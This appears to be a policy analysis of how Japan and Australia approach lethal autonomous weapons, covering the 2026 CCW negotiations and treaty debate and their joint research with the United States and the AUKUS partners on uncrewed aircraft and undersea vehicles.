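Both countries voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Neither was among the 21 states that introduced *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), a draft resolution that asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Not sponsoring the draft is weak evidence of their views, because many states vote for resolutions that they do not sponsor.

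The clearest difference between them is that Japan also opposes lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, as in its 2024 working paper, while the draft articles' only test is whether a weapon can comply with the law. This difference may be small in practice because Japan's wording covers few weapons.

### What states agreed in September 2026

The CCW's expert group had until the end of 2026 to agree on "elements of an instrument", the possible contents of a future agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding. Australia and Japan both took an active part. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted national and group statements at the March session. Five countries spoke ten or more times, Australia spoke the next most often, and Japan was among the others that spoke at least five times.

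The group reached consensus at its last session in early September, including on how to characterise the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, but negotiators changed the text before adopting it. States also agreed that humanitarian law applies, that complying with it requires control and human judgement, and that they should take steps to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

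But at a preparatory meeting a few days later, some delegates objected to the changes made to reach consensus. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, and had weaker language on prohibitions. Italy's delegate noted that people can exercise control "directly or indirectly", which seems to allow an officer to set limits in advance instead of approving each target.

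Japan called the result "remarkable", although its own R&D guideline is stricter in some respects, since it covers both reliability and traceability. Japan may have thought a weaker text that Russia and the United States supported was worth more than a stronger one without their support.

The group also failed to agree on when states should review a weapon again after modifying it, according to the French and American delegates. This question makes Australia's preferred safeguard difficult to apply to machine learning.

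### The argument over a binding treaty

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the 128, but the CCW does not decide by majority vote.

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law is too vague. Austria warned that without one, each country would interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand thought a binding agreement would give everyone the same obligations and strengthen compliance. Some states also object on moral grounds. Sri Lanka and the Palestinian delegation wanted to prohibit systems that target people, however accurate they are, according to the United Nations' transcript of 7 September 2026.

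They also consider the matter urgent. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reported that militaries were already deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. In August the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC wanted states to negotiate a binding agreement in 2027.

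Japan says that rules must be "both universal and effective". Its disarmament ambassador, Ichikawa (2026), said on 7 September that talks should stay in the CCW because its members include the "major players", and should work towards rules that everyone can accept. Ichikawa did not ask for negotiations to begin. Singapore made the argument more directly the next day, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective without the countries most capable of building these weapons.

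Australia has also defended the CCW. In a working paper for the annual meeting of November 2025, Australia (2025) said it remained convinced that the convention "is equipped to address new weapons technologies", but deplored the "obstructionist tactics" that had cut the meeting from three days to one. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. SafeGround (2025), an Australian campaign group, argued that a handful of states abuse the consensus rule and that no decisive progress is possible in the CCW, while Australia insists on it as the only place for talks.

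Australia and Japan's own record weakens their case for waiting for the major powers. Both joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. States negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Ichikawa stressed the importance of including major players, but in the same statement he promised Japan's continued support for both treaties. Australia reaffirmed its commitment to the mine ban in its 2025 paper.

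In reply, the two governments could point out that Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine ban since 2025 because they fear Russia, which was never bound by it. Countries that fear a better-armed neighbour might leave a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason, and both Japan and Australia worry about China. But the mine ban had lasted more than 25 years before those departures, and most of its members remain. A treaty without the major powers would probably be worth less than a universal one, but it could still be worth having if countries never agree on a universal one.

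### The outcome in November

At the CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

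The proposal failed, and on 21 November members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the text, and that members left open whether any future measures would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that some would view it less positively. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

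The result is much closer to what Japan requested in September than to what the seven states proposed, because the talks continue in the CCW and every member keeps its veto. It also fits Australia's long-standing preference for that forum. Meanwhile, both countries can keep developing autonomous systems under existing law and their own reviews, so by 2028 they may be negotiating over weapons they already have in service.

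## What have Japan and Australia agreed to develop together at the Dialogue?

At the 2025 Dialogue, Japan, Australia and the United States announced a shared concept for flying crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. It is the only agreement Japan and Australia have reached at the Dialogue that is clearly about military autonomy. Most of their other joint work on autonomous systems comes from agreements they reached elsewhere, including in Hawaii, Melbourne and Canberra. The undersea vehicle project that Marles announced in Singapore in 2026 is part of AUKUS, and Japan has no announced role in it.

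### The statements from Singapore

The Japanese, Australian and American defence ministers met at the Dialogue on 3 June 2023. In the US Department of Defense's *United States-Japan-Australia Trilateral Defense Ministers' Meeting (TDMM) 2023 Joint Statement* (2023), they said they wanted a framework for joint research, development, test and evaluation "at the earliest possible opportunity". The statement contains nothing on AI, autonomy or uncrewed systems, but the ministers later used the framework to discuss autonomous aircraft.

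The three ministers issued no such statement at the 2024 Dialogue because they met that year in Hawaii in May and in Darwin in November.

They returned to Singapore on 31 May 2025. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Trilateral Defence Consultations Ministerial Meeting Joint Statement* (2025), they said their air forces had completed a "Trilateral Concept on Human Machine Teaming in the Air Domain" and that they were pleased to implement it. Nakatani and Marles met separately the next day and agreed to promote cooperation on defence equipment and technology, but the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-Australia Defense Ministerial Meeting (Summary)* (2025) does not mention AI or autonomy.

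On 30 May 2026 the two countries held their first three-way defence ministers' meeting with New Zealand. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan–Australia–New Zealand Trilateral Defence Ministers' Meeting (Breakfast Meeting)* (2026) covers joint exercises, the Pacific islands and Japanese frigates, but not AI or uncrewed systems. On 29 May, the military chiefs of Japan, Australia and the Philippines and the American commander in the region signed terms of reference for sharing information and planning naval activities. McLearnon's report on the signing, *DCC Signs Terms of Reference at Shangri-La* (2026), does not mention AI either.

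The Japanese, Australian and American ministers probably did not hold a joint meeting in Singapore in 2026. Marles did not include one when he listed his meetings for reporters on the last day, according to the Australian Department of Defence. Koizumi and Hegseth discussed work with Australia when they met on 30 May. They welcomed a three-country framework for sharing information about air and missile threats, which they named TRISHIP, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministerial Meeting (Summary)* (2026). They also welcomed progress on "technology cooperation" without naming a technology.

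### How the research arrangement works

The three ministers signed the RDT&E arrangement in Hawaii on 2 May 2024, a month before that year's Dialogue. It does not commit anyone to build anything. Governments generally use such an arrangement to settle the terms that every joint project needs, such as who pays, who owns the results and how to protect secrets, so that scientists can add projects without renegotiating those terms.

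The ministers named two fields to discuss under it, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *United States-Japan-Australia Trilateral Defense Ministers' Meeting (TDMM) 2024 Joint Statement* (2024). One was autonomous systems and "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. The other was composite materials for aircraft.

Australia, Japan and the United States started with materials. In March 2026 they signed a project to use computer models to test how damage starts and spreads in composite aircraft parts, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Australia, Japan and US to jointly test advanced aircraft materials*. Starting there is not very surprising, since it is probably much easier for a government to share data about cracks in a wing than the software that controls how a combat aircraft behaves.

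### Flying with uncrewed aircraft

In human-machine teaming in the air, a pilot gives an uncrewed aircraft a task, such as searching an area ahead, and the aircraft's software flies it. The uncrewed aircraft can carry a radar or missiles closer to the enemy while the pilot stays further back. Boeing developed one such aircraft, the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, in Australia. EX2's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to feature in EX Valiant Shield 2026* describes plans for it to fly with crewed fighters in an exercise, on offensive and defensive missions against enemy aircraft.

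The ministers announced the title of their shared concept but not its content. A military concept usually describes how forces expect to fight with a new kind of equipment. A shared one would probably cover which jobs the uncrewed aircraft do, what information they exchange with crewed aircraft, and what a pilot from one country can direct another country's aircraft to do. Without discussing this, the three air forces might buy aircraft that could not work together.

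A concept does not normally oblige a country to buy an aircraft, and it does not replace national rules of engagement, the orders that determine when forces may fire.

Suppose a Japanese pilot is directing an Australian Ghost Bat, and its software classifies an aircraft detected by its radar as hostile and proposes an attack. The shared concept could ensure that the proposal appears on the pilot's screen in a form the pilot understands. The two governments would still have to decide whether the pilot may approve the shot, whether an Australian officer must also agree, and whether the software may fire on a general instruction the pilot gave ten minutes earlier. If Japan required approval for every shot and Australia did not, they could adopt the stricter practice for joint missions, or each could keep its uncrewed aircraft under its own pilots.

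Japan and Australia have continued the work in bilateral meetings. When their foreign and defence ministers met in Tokyo in September 2025, they planned for Japanese air force personnel to observe MQ-28A flight tests and train in 2026, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Twelfth Japan–Australia 2+2 Foreign and Defence Ministerial Consultations* (2025). In Melbourne on 18 April 2026, Marles and Koizumi welcomed an arrangement that lets the two countries carry out formal activities with the aircraft, according to the ministry's *Joint Statement Australia-Japan Defence Ministers' Meeting 18 April 2026, Melbourne, Australia* (2026).

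So far Japan has agreed only to study the aircraft, not to buy it or help build it. According to Kadidal's *Japan, Australia to co-operate on MQ-28A to advance JASDF manned-unmanned teaming*, a Japanese ministry spokesperson said the research would take place in Australia during Japan's 2026 fiscal year, which ends in March 2027. Japan wants to find out whether it can feasibly use uncrewed aircraft alongside its crewed ones. The spokesperson expected the work to include training in running flight tests, but could not say when it would begin.

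### Communicating with undersea vehicles

Japan and Australia signed a joint research project called Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Undersea Warfare on 23 January 2024, more than four months before that year's Dialogue. It was the first project under a separate two-country research arrangement from June 2023, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia and Japan sign joint research project* (2024). The project is narrower than its name suggests, since the Japanese Ministry of Defense described its aim as underwater acoustic communication that would eventually let the two countries' uncrewed vehicles work together.

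Ordinary radio signals fade within a few metres of seawater, so undersea vehicles communicate by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a command takes ten seconds to reach a vehicle 15 kilometres away, and the reply takes another ten. The link also carries very little data, enough for a position or a short order but not for live video.

This makes the research more relevant to human control than its technical aim suggests. The operator of an armed aircraft can often watch a target on a screen before approving a strike, but the operator of an armed undersea vehicle would have to rely on a brief, delayed message, or set limits before launch and let the vehicle act within them. Better communication would give the undersea operator more chances to intervene.

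The project was still under way in September 2025. By then the two countries had finished another, Multi-Vehicle Autonomy, which was meant to help uncrewed systems operate in difficult terrain without GPS or maps, as Grevatt explained in *Japan, Australia launch defence technology projects*.

### The AUKUS project

Under the AUKUS project announced on 30 May 2026, the three members will develop payloads (the equipment a vehicle carries) and supporting systems for the undersea vehicles they already have, rather than build a new one. Marles wanted the payloads to be interchangeable between different countries' vehicles. He expected Britain and the United States to contribute about as much as Australia, for a total of hundreds of millions of dollars.

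When reporters asked whether the payloads would be offensive, Marles said only that they covered the full range of what the vehicles can do. But the official list of purposes includes "strike capabilities", along with protecting seabed infrastructure, surveillance, logistics, hunting submarines and clearing mines, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* (2026).

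Britain later took the lead on three payloads. Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) describes them as a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image; a sensor for finding submarines; and a "non-kinetic effector", which would act on a target without physically striking it, for example by jamming.

The partners are also testing weapons on these vehicles. On 13 September 2026 the British and American navies launched an inert torpedo from Excalibur, a British uncrewed submarine, according to *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026). They mainly wanted to show that the weapon and the vehicle could work together, so the test gives little evidence of how much the vehicle would decide for itself in an attack.

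The project is partly a response to criticism that Pillar II was trying to do too much. In April 2026 the British parliament's defence committee called Pillar II's progress "disappointing and inadequate", as Dobell (2026) reported in *At sea amid ships, cables & drones*. Witnesses had told the committee that Pillar II's eight areas of work, from AI to undersea systems, were too broad and made it harder to deliver anything. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* now lists six fields, with AI and autonomy combined into one. Developing payloads also means the three navies don't have to agree on a common vehicle. The pact dates from 2021, but the project's first deliveries are not due until 2027.

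### Japan's place outside the pact

AUKUS has opened some of its testing to Japan. In September 2024 the partners named maritime autonomous systems as the first area for cooperation. Japan observed an exercise the next month, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia-Japan-United States Trilateral Defence Ministers' Meeting November 2024 Joint Statement* (2024).

Japan took part in a test for the first time in July 2025, at Jervis Bay in Australia, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan's participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (2025). Japan and the three AUKUS countries used sound to give tasks to an uncrewed underwater vehicle, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners make waves acoustic communication testing* (2025).

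Testing together is a much smaller commitment than sharing the cost and results of a development project. Two months after Jervis Bay, Japan and Australia were still promising to discuss "further opportunities" under Pillar II. The Australian Submarine Agency's account of the 2026 payload project does not mention Japan, and Naval Today names only the three members' fleets as recipients. Marles said in 2024 that the members needed results of their own before bringing Japan in, and they have yet to produce any.

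Japan has meanwhile reached a similar technical goal outside the pact. During Keen Sword 27, an exercise in Japan, a Japanese underwater vehicle sent its position to an Australian communication node, which passed it through an American gateway to an American ground station. A command then travelled back to the vehicle. Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026), which reported the experiment on 3 November, did not mention the 2024 research project, so it is unclear how much that project contributed.

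### Whose rules would apply?

None of these joint texts sets shared rules for testing autonomous systems, keeping them under human control or reviewing whether they are lawful. The closest commitment is the ministers' September 2025 promise to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in the region, including through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. The ministers listed this promise under economic security and cyber, not defence.

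Later agreements have not filled the gap. On 4 May 2026, the two prime ministers made testing emerging technologies a priority in the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Leaders Statement on Enhanced Defence and Security Cooperation*, but did not mention AI. On 18 August, Marles and Koizumi promised a framework for using Australian ranges to test long-range weapons and "autonomous capabilities". The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Ministerial statement on enhancing Australia-Japan defence cooperation, Canberra, Australia* (2026) does not specify what an autonomous system would have to demonstrate there.

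Japan and Australia have good reasons to set such rules separately. Additional Protocol I requires each country to review the weapons it acquires, regardless of who helped develop them. Scientists working on underwater communication have little need for a joint policy on who may fire a weapon, and negotiating one could delay useful research.

This becomes less convincing as the systems become more connected. In the Keen Sword experiment, a command reached a Japanese vehicle through Australian and American equipment. If the vehicle were armed, the three countries would need to agree on whose officers could order it to attack, because Japan's guideline requires a responsible chain of command. Interchangeable payloads raise a related problem for AUKUS. A torpedo that passes legal review on a vehicle with good sonar may be more likely to hit the wrong ship when launched from one with worse sonar.

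The test ranges would be a practical place for Japan and Australia to start. They could agree to test each system on the same difficult cases, such as a fishing boat close to a warship or a lost communication link, and share the results. Each government could then judge those results against its own limits.
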